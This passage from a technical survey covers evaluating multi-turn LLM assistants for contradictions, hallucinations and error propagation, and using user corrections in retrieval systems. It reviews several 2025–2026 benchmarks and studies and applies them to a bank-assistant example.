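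Removing the store hardly affected GPT-5, but Llama-3.1-8B's F1 fell from 0.427 to 0.191. Lewis and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble finding the relevant earlier statement in a transcript, and that a list of claims makes up for this. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it had matched GPT-5's accuracy on the students' turns but its score still fell nearly as much as Llama's, from 0.727 to 0.500. Keeping the store seems sensible unless a test shows that the chosen model doesn't need it.

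None of these dialogues involved retrieval, so they are an imperfect match for the assistants VISTA was meant for. The lack of passages may also have put the default version at a disadvantage. Without them, VISTA can verify few factual claims, and it stores claims it can't verify only if it labels them out-of-scope. The first statement about the brother could therefore have been missing from the store when the second appeared. The prompt for step 3 may have added to the problem because it defines "contradicted" as a conflict with the reference text, although another line allows the model to use the store to check for contradictions of earlier turns. The default version might do better with a real retrieval-based assistant, but this experiment can't show that.

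As with checks against the passages, false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Based on the published precision and recall, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 36 of the 250 consistent dialogues when it ran VISTA with the full history, and about 20 when it was used as a plain judge. If only 1 reply in 100 contradicted the history, about 6% of VISTA's flags and 10% of the judge's would be correct.

Adding the full history has another possible drawback, which the experiment didn't measure. It puts the assistant's earlier mistakes back into the prompt for step 2, where the model may treat an earlier "closing costs $60" as support for a later "$60". The store was designed to keep such claims out. It would be safer to use the full transcript only to look for contradictions, and the passages and store to look for support.

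### Recognising a revision

In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) try to separate contradictions from changes that the user asked for. A language model turns each message into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "brand – has slogan – Fueling your day". Fixed rules then compare new statements with older ones on the same subject. The rules check for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers, and different values where only one can be true.

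In their example, a user is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day". The user later writes, "Please change the slogan to 'Morning Spark: Relax and unwind'." The word "change" marks the message as a revision, so the program leaves the old slogan out of the comparison for that turn. The assistant can then discuss the new slogan without a penalty. The other listed markers are "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead".

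The filter is easy to inspect, but it depends heavily on wording. It would miss "Sorry, I opened it eight months ago", which contains none of the listed words. It also checks only the user's message, so an assistant's correction of itself, such as "I was wrong about the $60. It costs $40", would probably still look like two conflicting numbers. For a bank, the filter would need further rules for corrections and new evidence.

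There is also little evidence for the revision filter. Shil and Samui built a diagnostic set of six conversations, one of which tests a revision (the user changes the main dish from tacos to salmon). They report an average F1 of 0.798 across five kinds of conflict, compared with 0.604 for a GPT-4o judge that saw the history. They report no score for revisions. They also designed the conversations to target specific rules in their own system, which probably favours it.

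In one of Shil and Samui's worked examples, the rules penalize a reply that contradicts nothing. After a discussion of whether skipping breakfast slows metabolism, the assistant adds that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source, and a rule for "semantic drift" lowers the turn's logic score to 0.55. Shil and Samui write that the turn still passes, but under their published rules it should fail, because a logic score below 0.60 limits the overall score to 0.40 and a turn needs 0.60 to pass.

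The method is, however, much cheaper to run, at $0.71 for 1,000 turns compared with $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge. Its flags are also quick to review because each one includes the two conflicting statements and the rule that applied. A team using an LLM judge can get similar detail by prompting it to quote both statements and say whether the user had withdrawn the earlier one.

### Planting subtle contradictions

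Real contradictions are rare, so someone who wants to test a judge usually has to create them. Tang and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Choose a source document (a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report) and a style for the user, such as sceptical or misinformed.
2. Have a language model plan and write two conversations about the document. One is sound, and the other has a single flaw in one turn.
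3. Have a model check that the plan makes sense, that the flaw appears only in the intended turn, and that the document supports everything else.
4. Show a judge both conversations. It must identify the better one, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right.

In a conversation with a self-contradiction, the assistant makes a correct claim and later changes it slightly, for example from "primary factor" to "one of several factors". The later turn is worded differently but has the same confident tone and a similar length, so a reader who skims won't notice the change. In the conversation without the flaw, the assistant keeps its qualifiers consistent. The model writes the conversations separately, so the judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the one line that differs.

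Many attempts to plant a self-contradiction fail. Of 132 pairs with a planted self-contradiction, 96 passed the automatic checks and 88 reached the final benchmark. The pairs that passed the checks distinguished well between judges. Tang and colleagues discarded pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, which removed only 2 of the 96, compared with 52 of 156 for fabricated answers, another type of flaw in the benchmark.

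Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks highest in the final ranking, with a rating of 1959, and gpt-oss-20b ranks lowest, with 762. On this scale, a judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds of getting it right. But self-contradictions make up only 88 of the 652 pairs, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that a judge is good at finding them. The weakest judges often noticed a flaw but mistook a self-contradiction for evasion.

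A judge's rank can also depend on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the published pairs and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. A team should therefore avoid testing a judge on contradictions that the same model wrote.

These shifts may not all be contradictions. A primary factor can also be one of several factors, so the two statements are strictly compatible. The same is true when a bank's assistant first says "You'll pay $40" and later "A fee may apply". The written guidelines should cover such cases, and a reasonable rule is to count a shift if the customer might act differently because of it.

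A bank can build a test set of contradictions from its own logs by changing a detail, such as the age of the account, in a later reply of a consistent conversation. The test set should also include legitimate changes, such as announced corrections, updates by the customer and revisions to the fee schedule. Otherwise a detector that flags every change will get a perfect score.

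## Testing whole conversations

If the bank's assistant wrongly quotes a $60 closing fee in its second reply, the error stays in the history, which the model rereads before writing each later reply. Designers of multi-turn tests have to choose whether to let such mistakes affect later replies or to start every model from the same error-free history.

### What to fix and what to leave open

| Choice | Option | What it can show | What it misses or distorts |
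| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Fixed transcript, including the assistant's earlier replies | Which model handles the same turn best | The effects of a model's own earlier mistakes |
| User | Fixed questions, with the model's own replies | Whether a model's mistakes affect its later replies | How users react to a mistake, since the next question never changes |
| User | A language model playing the user | How a conversation develops after a good or bad reply | Comparisons between models, since each gets different questions |
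| Retrieval | Fixed passages | Whether the model uses good evidence properly | Failed searches |
| Retrieval | Live search | How well the whole assistant works | Which part failed, unless someone inspects the passages |
| Passages | New ones each turn | Whether the search keeps up when the topic changes | How the model copes with a growing pile of old passages |
| Passages | Accumulated over the conversation | Whether the model picks the right passage from the pile | A failed search, if an older passage happens to contain the answer |
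| Grading | Last reply only | Whether the conversation ends well | Where a mistake began |
| Grading | Every reply | Where the first mistake appears and how far it spreads | Error counts, if one mistake counts several times |

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed transcripts and grades only the last reply. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, without retrieval. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. In early 2025, the best of the six models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the tests. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of those six models had failed.

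Their grading method is still useful. An LLM judge that read the whole conversation agreed with human raters only 36% of the time. When it only had to answer a prepared yes-or-no question about the reply, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts, agreement rose to 93%. For the bank, the question could be "Does the reply treat the account as less than six months old?"

### MTRAG

MTRAG, the predecessor of MTRAG-UN, contains 110 conversations about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government web pages and cloud-computing documentation. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators create the conversations by chatting with a live assistant. At each turn, the annotator wrote a question, corrected the set of retrieved passages, and could edit the reply before moving on. Annotators edited the reply in 92% of turns.

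Each of the 842 tasks consists of one question and the conversation before it. The benchmark therefore covers every turn, but it always supplies the corrected history, so a fee that a model would have misquoted in its second reply cannot affect its fifth.

Katsis and colleagues gave nine models new passages for each question, in three versions. The first contained only the passages that annotators had marked as relevant, the second added search results to bring the total to five, and the third contained only the top five search results. Judges scored the replies by comparing them with a reference answer. On the 426 tasks that allowed all three versions, GPT-4o scored 0.73, 0.68 and 0.66. Most of the drop came from adding distracting passages, even though the needed evidence was still there.

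The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. The same human-written reference answers scored 0.86 against the reference passages but only 0.67 against the live search results. GPT-4o scored 0.65 with live search, almost as high as the human answers, so its low score probably reflects the search more than the model.

The search did much worse after the first turn. With rewritten queries, the best search engine returned 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for first questions, but only 47% for later ones. References to earlier turns, such as "it", don't explain much of this drop, because later questions that made sense on their own did only slightly better (48%) than those that didn't (42%). First questions may have been easier to search for, because annotators took them from a prepared list and had written some while looking at a particular document.

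A team could have a language model write its test conversations instead, but these may be too easy. Katsis and colleagues tried this with the same documents. The generated conversations drew on an average of 4.6 different relevant passages, compared with 16.9 in the human ones, and the questions meant to be unanswerable often had at least a partial answer. Every model they tested got a higher faithfulness score on the generated conversations.

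### SemEval-2026 Task 8

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions for language systems. Task 8 in 2026 used MTRAG as training data and tested systems on new conversations from the same four domains. The task had three tracks.

| Track | What the system received | What it had to produce | Teams | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Conversation and document collection | A ranked list of passages | 38 | 0.578 |
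| B | Conversation and reference passages | A reply | 26 | 0.783 |
| C | Conversation and document collection | Passages and a reply | 29 | 0.586 |

The score for Track A is nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first five results. For the other two tracks, IBM's *MTRAGEval* page gives the ranking rule as the harmonic mean of three scores:

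HM = 3 / (1/RB_alg + 1/RB_llm + 1/RL_F)

RB_alg measures the response's overlap with the reference answer and the passages, RB_llm uses an LLM judge to compare the response with the reference answer, and RL_F measures faithfulness to the passages. A correct refusal scores 1 on all three, while a false refusal or false acceptance scores 0.

The harmonic mean penalizes a system that does badly on any one score. H-RAG, a system from Elchafei and colleagues, searches small chunks and gives the model larger sections. It scored 0.25, 0.65 and 0.27 on the three measures in Track C. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.39, while their harmonic mean is 0.32. The judge evidently rated its replies as close to the reference answers, but the faithfulness check found little support for them.

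The winner of Track A, which Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) describe in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, combined the results of five rewrites of each question. Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) point out in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that it may have had an advantage because it used Elser, the search engine that annotators had used to build the conversations.

Their own system came third, with 0.545. It found no relevant passage in the top five for 16.8% of questions. Of the questions with very low scores, 85.7% had no relevant passage even in the top ten, so reordering those results would not have helped. These questions were concentrated in later turns, especially after the fifth.

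*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won Track B. Seven models answered each question, and GPT-4o-mini chose the most faithful reply. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the strongest baseline. The team also found a flaw in the test, which supplied no passages for any of its 97 unanswerable questions, out of 507 questions in total. Their program replied "I don't have an answer" whenever there were no passages, so it got full marks on 19% of the test without any model judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

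Bondarenko and colleagues argue that their lead doesn't depend on this shortcut, because the combination also beat the best single model on answerable questions. But the margin there was only 0.003, compared with 0.035 on the whole test, so the shortcut probably explains much of the larger margin. A high score in Track B therefore doesn't show that a system would decline to answer when the search returns a page about credit cards instead of bank accounts.

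Questions with several possible meanings were a bigger problem. If a customer with two accounts asks "What does closing it cost?", the assistant should ask which account they mean. The winning system scored 0.37 on 78 questions of this kind, compared with 0.79 on answerable ones. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that their judge sometimes rated a confident answer higher than a request for clarification. Rosenthal and colleagues also found in MTRAG-UN that models usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. Models also did worse when the user questioned or hadn't understood the previous reply than on ordinary follow-ups.

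The best score in Track C was about 0.2 lower than in Track B. Some of that gap comes from failed searches, and some probably comes from losing the shortcut, because a live search nearly always returns something.

### HalluHard and the cited source

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, let the conversation develop instead of fixing it in advance. They collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Models answer from memory or with web search. There is no fixed set of passages, so the judge checks each claim against its cited source:

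1. It extracts claims and their citations from the reply. Fan and colleagues sampled five claims per reply.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It downloads the full text of the most relevant sources, including PDFs, and selects the passages that bear on the claim.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no.

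For coding questions, the judge reads the whole reply and looks for packages and functions that don't exist.

One model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to support a claim that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the error.

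The strongest setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search had a rate of 38.2%. Without search, their rates were 60.0% and 53.8%. These averages combine the share of wrong claims in three subjects with the share of wrong replies in coding, so the share of conversations with at least one error would be higher.

For research questions, the table shows the two kinds of failure separately, each as a percentage of the claims checked. The middle column is the total minus the first column.

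| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source that doesn't support the claim | All hallucinated claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Web search removed most of the bad citations for both models. It also halved how often Opus cited a real source that didn't support its claim, but hardly changed this rate for GPT-5.2. The models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, so the details of many papers were hard to verify. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that were easier to read.

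With web search on, more than three quarters of the errors in both models involved a real source. A bank that tests only whether the links in its assistant's replies work would miss errors like these.

On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the cited source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Newer models than those tested are now available and probably do better, since the average hallucination rate without search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both without reasoning.

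### Why errors grow over turns

In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. So the rate also depends on what the user asks, and a rise over turns doesn't by itself prove that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

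Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, tested the possible causes separately. They took 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, and wrote one to four questions leading up to each. The model answers all of them, but only the last answer is scored, using an automatic check against a list of facts it should contain. The last question makes sense on its own, so they could also ask it without the earlier conversation.

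Most models did worse when given the history. Qwen-2.5-7B's score, which combines the correctness and completeness of its answers, fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and the model used 48% more text for each correct fact. The length and quality of the history were two obvious possible causes.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by giving the same model different amounts of history before the last question. With more history, its answers became wordier but only slightly less factual, and hallucination showed no clear pattern.

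To test the effect of the quality of earlier replies, they replaced the model's own replies in 100 finance conversations with answers that people had written from evidence. The final answers were better than those given with the model's own replies or with no history. They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone and changed the preceding turn. Correct but irrelevant material did the least harm, and a false statement about the topic did the most.

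In unaltered conversations, the quality of the earlier replies correlated modestly with the factuality of the final one (r = 0.36), accounting for about 13% of the variation. This correlation could also arise because a model that knows little about a topic answers every question about it badly. The experiments with replaced replies are better evidence that the history itself matters.

Retrieval may reduce the problem. With a search before the last answer, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 40.8% without history and 40.2% with it, a drop of 0.6 points instead of 2.2. Searching at every turn raised the score to 41.0%. That is only 0.2 points above the score without history, too small a difference to support Chen and colleagues' claim that it reversed the decline. Using the whole conversation as the search query gave the worst result, 37.8%. Katsis and colleagues had found that such queries often retrieved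 the same passages repeatedly.

### Replaying a conversation without the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a study from September, measured the causal effect of a model's earlier replies more directly. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the instructions for a task into pieces, and have a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time.
2. Replay the same user messages, but replace every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged".
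3. Have the model write the last reply again, and compare its score with the original.

Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations with five models and six kinds of task. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.013 to 0.041. Revealing the instructions gradually instead of all at once had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

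The effect varied widely by task and model. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions, but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. It also fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2. On tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded after the change, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from shortening the history. In 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until the text was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so length was not the reason.

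Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the gradual version had done worse. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements are probably luck, because the conversations had all gone badly the first time and each one got about six attempts. When they repeated the replacements with the largest effects in 60 conversations, only 71.7% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

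Both studies found that length has little effect on accuracy, but they seem to disagree about how much harm earlier replies do. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of factuality mainly to bad material in the history, while Li and colleagues recovered only a small part of the loss by removing the replies. However, the two experiments changed different things. Replacing replies with "Acknowledged" removes good ones as well as bad, and the finance conversations suggest that good replies help.

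The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the history. The last question in KnowMT-Bench is complete in itself, so a model can ignore the earlier turns. In the conversations of Li and colleagues, the user's requirements are spread over several turns, and a model may fail to put them together even if none of its replies was wrong. A bank's assistant has to handle both situations, and the customer's remark about the four-month-old account is a requirement of this second kind. Deleting all of an assistant's earlier replies would therefore be risky, although a team could reasonably remove those it knows to be wrong.

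The difficulty is finding them, since a bad final reply doesn't show which turn caused it. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records this as "before 6 p.m.", which rules out the right flight, and every later question only narrows down the wrong list. When the user rejects the flight it suggests, their method gives each recorded constraint i a score:

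c_i = the sum of b(x) over every option x that constraint i rules out

Here b(x) is the estimated probability, after the rejection, that x is what the user wants. A constraint that rules out many likely options gets a high score. The assistant drops constraints with very high scores, asks the user to confirm doubtful ones, and keeps the rest.

In conversations where the mistakes arose naturally, this method needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative tested. It works only when the assistant can list the options, and it assumes that the user's confirmation is correct. A bank's assistant could apply it to a list of accounts or fees. If a customer objected to a quoted fee, the assistant could ask "Did you open the account less than six months ago?" instead of starting again.

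## Collecting user reports and using them as evidence of error

When a customer objects to a fee quoted by a bank's assistant, the assistant may still correct itself within the conversation. But the bank learns nothing from the exchange unless someone collects the objection, links it to the reply and checks who was right.

### What each channel records

| Channel | Example | What it records | What is usually missing |
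| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A thumbs-down under "Closing costs $60" | Which reply the customer disliked | The reason |
| Correction in the chat | "No, I told you I opened it four months ago." | The disputed claim, and sometimes the right answer | Anything that marks the message as a report |
| Complaint | "Your chatbot said closing was free, and then you charged me $40." | The harm, often weeks later | A link to the conversation |
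| Review | "The assistant makes things up." | A general impression | The question, the reply and the date |

Ratings are easy to count because each belongs to one reply, but a thumbs-down can mean either that the stated fee was wrong or that the customer resents paying it. A thumbs-up is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a customer who is told there is no fee will probably be pleased whether or not that is true. Complaints arrive late, but they can reveal errors that the customer couldn't have noticed during the chat, and staff can often find the conversation from the customer's name and the date. They usually can't trace a review this way, so reviews are more useful as hints about what to look for in the logs.

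One wrong reply can lead to several reports, such as a thumbs-down, an angry message and a complaint, so a team should count disputed replies instead of reports. For each disputed reply, the team needs the conversation history and the retrieved passages as they were when the system replied, so that a labeller can check the disputed claim in the same way as any other.

That check can show that the customer is wrong. Suppose the assistant says that closing an account costs $40, and the customer writes, "It's free now, I saw it on your website." If the bank has abolished the fee, the assistant probably relied on an outdated page, and somebody has to update the index. If the customer was looking at the page about credit cards, the reply was right. It helps to record the report, the labeller's verdict and the type of error in separate columns.

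### Finding corrections in chat logs

Corrections in the chat are the most informative reports, but they are mixed in with thousands of ordinary messages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to read whole conversations and pick out the user messages that commented on the assistant's performance, ignoring new questions and neutral chat. The model sorted these messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback. The examples here are from the bank.

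| Kind of feedback | Example | What a labeller learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant the fee for closing my bank account." | The reply probably missed the question |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said four months, not eight." | Which claim the customer disputes, and what they believe is right |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | The customer disputes something in the reply |
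| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The customer has doubts |

Much of this feedback expresses a preference, so a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, filtered it and kept the 47.9% that seemed to apply to anyone with the same question. It kept feedback about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information, and discarded matters of taste and anything specific to one user's circumstances. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

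This filter suits the study's purpose of finding feedback that could improve a model for everyone, but it's a poor fit for a team looking for history contradictions. "I told you I opened it four months ago" is about one customer's account, so the filter would probably discard it, although the reply was plainly wrong. A bank could instead ask whether the user claims that the reply conflicts with a fact, with the documents or with something said earlier. This would still remove complaints about tone but keep the customer's complaint about the account.

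The filter also doesn't establish that the user is right. It uses only the conversation and the feedback, so a confident but mistaken correction can pass. The 47.9% is therefore the share of feedback that looks useful, and the share that identifies a real error could well be lower.

### Revising replies with and without the feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether feedback helps a model repair its reply. Real conversations rarely come with a known right answer, so they also planted errors of their own:

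1. They took 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model.
2. Gemini-3-Flash planted an error in each answer, in four separate versions. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a similar one, or reversed a logical condition.
3. The same model wrote the sort of short message a hurried user might send, explaining how to fix the error.
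4. A model tried to improve the flawed answer, once with this message and once without it.
5. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which did see the message, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

The errors could be small but serious. In one example of a deleted detail, a command that should remove inactive accounts from a database removes every account. Human annotators checked a sample of 64 flawed answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. The same method worked much less well on creative writing, where they confirmed only 59.4% of 32 answers, so the main results exclude creative writing.

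For the other half of the study, the researchers used 1,000 samples of feedback from real conversations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the revision resolved the issue.

| Errors and revising model | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 |
| Real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash | 70 | 89 |
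| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the running text of the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9%. The figures here are from its tables, which also break them down by type of error.)

Feedback clearly helps with planted errors, where the right answer is known. The smaller model gains most, because it finds few of the errors by itself. The results on real conversations are harder to interpret, because the judge checks whether the revision does what the user asked for, and only one of the two revisions was written by a model that had read the request. If a customer wrongly insists that the fee is $30 and the assistant changes its answer to $30, the judge may well count the issue as resolved. So the rise from 70% to 89% is good evidence that models can act on feedback, but not that the users were right.

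Another reason for caution is that the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Kappa can be low simply because one answer is much more common than the other, and that may explain part of the difference.

A thumbs-down contains much less information than a correction, but even a bare objection can help. In a smaller test, with 100 questions for each type of planted error, a message that named the problem without fixing it raised the resolution rate by about 6 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 17 for Qwen3-8B. A bare "Wrong" or "Nope" raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively, but didn't help with every type of error. When the planted error swapped cause and effect, Gemini-3-Flash fixed 84.8% without feedback and 79.6% after a bare objection, though with so few questions the difference could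 be chance.

The 70% without feedback suggests a simple way to sort reports, which the study did not test. A team could ask a model to check the disputed reply against the passages and history without showing it the customer's message. If the model objects to the same claim as the customer, the report deserves attention first. If it doesn't, the report may still be right, since Qwen3-8B missed about half of the planted errors on its own.

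### Why an LLM judge may prefer the uncorrected reply

Researchers often measure the value of feedback by asking an LLM judge which of two revisions is better. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this without showing the judge the feedback, the judge often preferred the revision written without feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision written with feedback had fixed the issue and the other had not. All figures are percentages, and ties make up the rest of each comparison.

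| Errors and revising model | Preferred the revision with feedback | Preferred the revision without | Preferred the one with feedback when only it fixed the issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted, Gemini-3-Flash | 27.2 | 37.8 | 54.6 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 34.3 | 80.8 |
| Real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash | 32.5 | 55.4 | 34.0 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 51.8 | 54.0 |

When both revisions fixed the error, the judge can reasonably prefer the one made without feedback if it is clearer. The last column removes the cases where both fixed it, and the judge still failed to choose the corrected answer in 45.4% of the 205 planted cases from Gemini-3-Flash.

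The judge could detect the errors when little else differed between two texts. When it compared each original answer with its nearly identical flawed copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Revisions differ in many other ways. Models that received feedback made more changes of substance, while those without it made more changes to tone, formatting and structure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours polish.

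They also found that models are worse at judging revisions of errors they struggle to repair themselves. When judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, Gemini-3-Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it had repaired the same flawed answer without help, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback. The 205 cases are by definition errors that Gemini-3-Flash couldn't repair alone, which helps explain the low 54.6%. A stronger judge would presumably do better on them, as Gemini-3.1-Pro did on the errors that Qwen3-8B failed on.

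In real conversations, the judge may sometimes have been right and the user wrong, and the last column doesn't distinguish those cases from bias. The planted errors are better evidence of bias, and they are enough to show that a bank shouldn't dismiss a customer's correction just because an LLM judge prefers the original reply.

Asking a specific yes-or-no question, like those in the MultiChallenge benchmark, is safer than asking for a general preference. The user's report identifies what to ask about, such as the age of the account, and the answer comes from the conversation history.

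### Corrections that later users can benefit from

A correction can be useful beyond the reply it corrects, because other customers will ask the same question. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into new documents for two assistants that companies use in customer support. One answers questions in a chat, and the other reads support tickets and suggests next steps. They search collections with a median size of about 450,000 documents.

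Users of these assistants leave ratings, comments and free-form corrections. A language model checks whether each piece of feedback, read with the conversation, contains enough information to write down a reusable fact. In a sample of 5,000 feedback events, 42.3% of those for the chat assistant and 21.5% of those for the ticket assistant contained enough. On a separate set of 200 events, the model agreed with human labels in 96.7% of cases.

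Both percentages are shares of the feedback received, and most replies presumably receive none, so neither is an error rate. The definition also leaves out feedback such as "That's not right", which may be justified but contains no fact to store. The share is likely to be lower for a public-facing assistant, because the people giving feedback here include product specialists and support engineers, who know the product much better than most bank customers know their bank's fee schedule.

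In one example, a user asks why an analyst can't reset a teammate's password, and the assistant replies that anyone with access to the admin panel can do it. The user marks this as wrong and explains that in version 8.2 of the portal only a "Workspace Owner" can. The system stores the correction as a short document, which Hazoom and colleagues call a factual nugget:

- a title, such as "Password reset role restriction in portal v8.2";
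- one to three sentences stating the fact and where it applies, without reference to the bad reply;
- optional sample questions that the fact answers, to help the search engine find it;
- a record of the original question, the feedback, the corrected answer, the date and the person responsible.

The system writes a correction as a separate document and leaves the company's own documents unchanged. A correction usually concerns one detail, and changing a sentence in the middle of a long procedure can break the rest of it. A separate document is also easy to withdraw. By default, it stays unpublished until an administrator or the owner of the company's documents approves it, but companies can choose automatic publication.

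Approving corrections before they are published is especially important for a retrieval-based assistant, because the search can return a published correction as evidence, and a reply that repeats it is faithful even if it is wrong. If a customer wrongly "corrected" the closing fee to $30 and the bank published this automatically, later replies of "$30" would pass every check against the passages that supplied the figure.

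Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much damage bad corrections do. Their system, PatchRAG, stores each correction i as the original question q_i, the corrected answer and the supporting evidence c_i. When a new question q arrives, it ranks the corrections by

S_i(q) = λ × sim(q, q_i) + (1 − λ) × sim(q, c_i)

where sim measures similarity of meaning and λ was 0.5 in the experiments. Comparing q with the old question helps when a customer asks "What do I pay to leave?" and the evidence mentions only "account closure". The system puts the best matches into the prompt, so the answering model needs no retraining.

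They tested it on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the answers match the reference answers.

| Corrections in the store | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None for these questions yet | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| Right answers | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| A quarter of the answers wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
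| Half wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Three quarters wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| A right and a wrong correction for each question | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |
| Corrections without an answer | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |

The system still performs well when a quarter of the corrections are wrong, but when half are wrong, it scores lower on HotpotQA than it did before any corrections. Corrections that didn't include an answer also lowered two of the three scores, so a report like "That's wrong" should be queued for a human labeller instead of stored as a fact.

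### Testing whether the correction takes effect

Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it. Hazoom and colleagues check whether the search passes the new document to the answering model, whether the reply cites it, and whether the reply reflects the correction. A document can pass the first check and fail the others, for example if the model receives both the old page and the correction and relies on the old page.

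The questions for this test should differ from the one that led to the correction, because the next customer won't use the same words. For 100 corrections to the chat assistant, Hazoom and colleagues collected 110 similar questions from five months of real traffic and had a language model write 300 more. They also took 160 support tickets that had led to corrections. The table compares the plain document with one the system tested and rewrote. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the search found the document, then the percentage in which the reply cited it.

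| Test questions | Plain correction | Tested and rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real questions | 52.3 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.1 |
| Questions written by a model | 64.1 / 57.3 | 93.7 / 86.1 |
| Support tickets | 35.1 / 29.7 | 78.2 / 70.4 |

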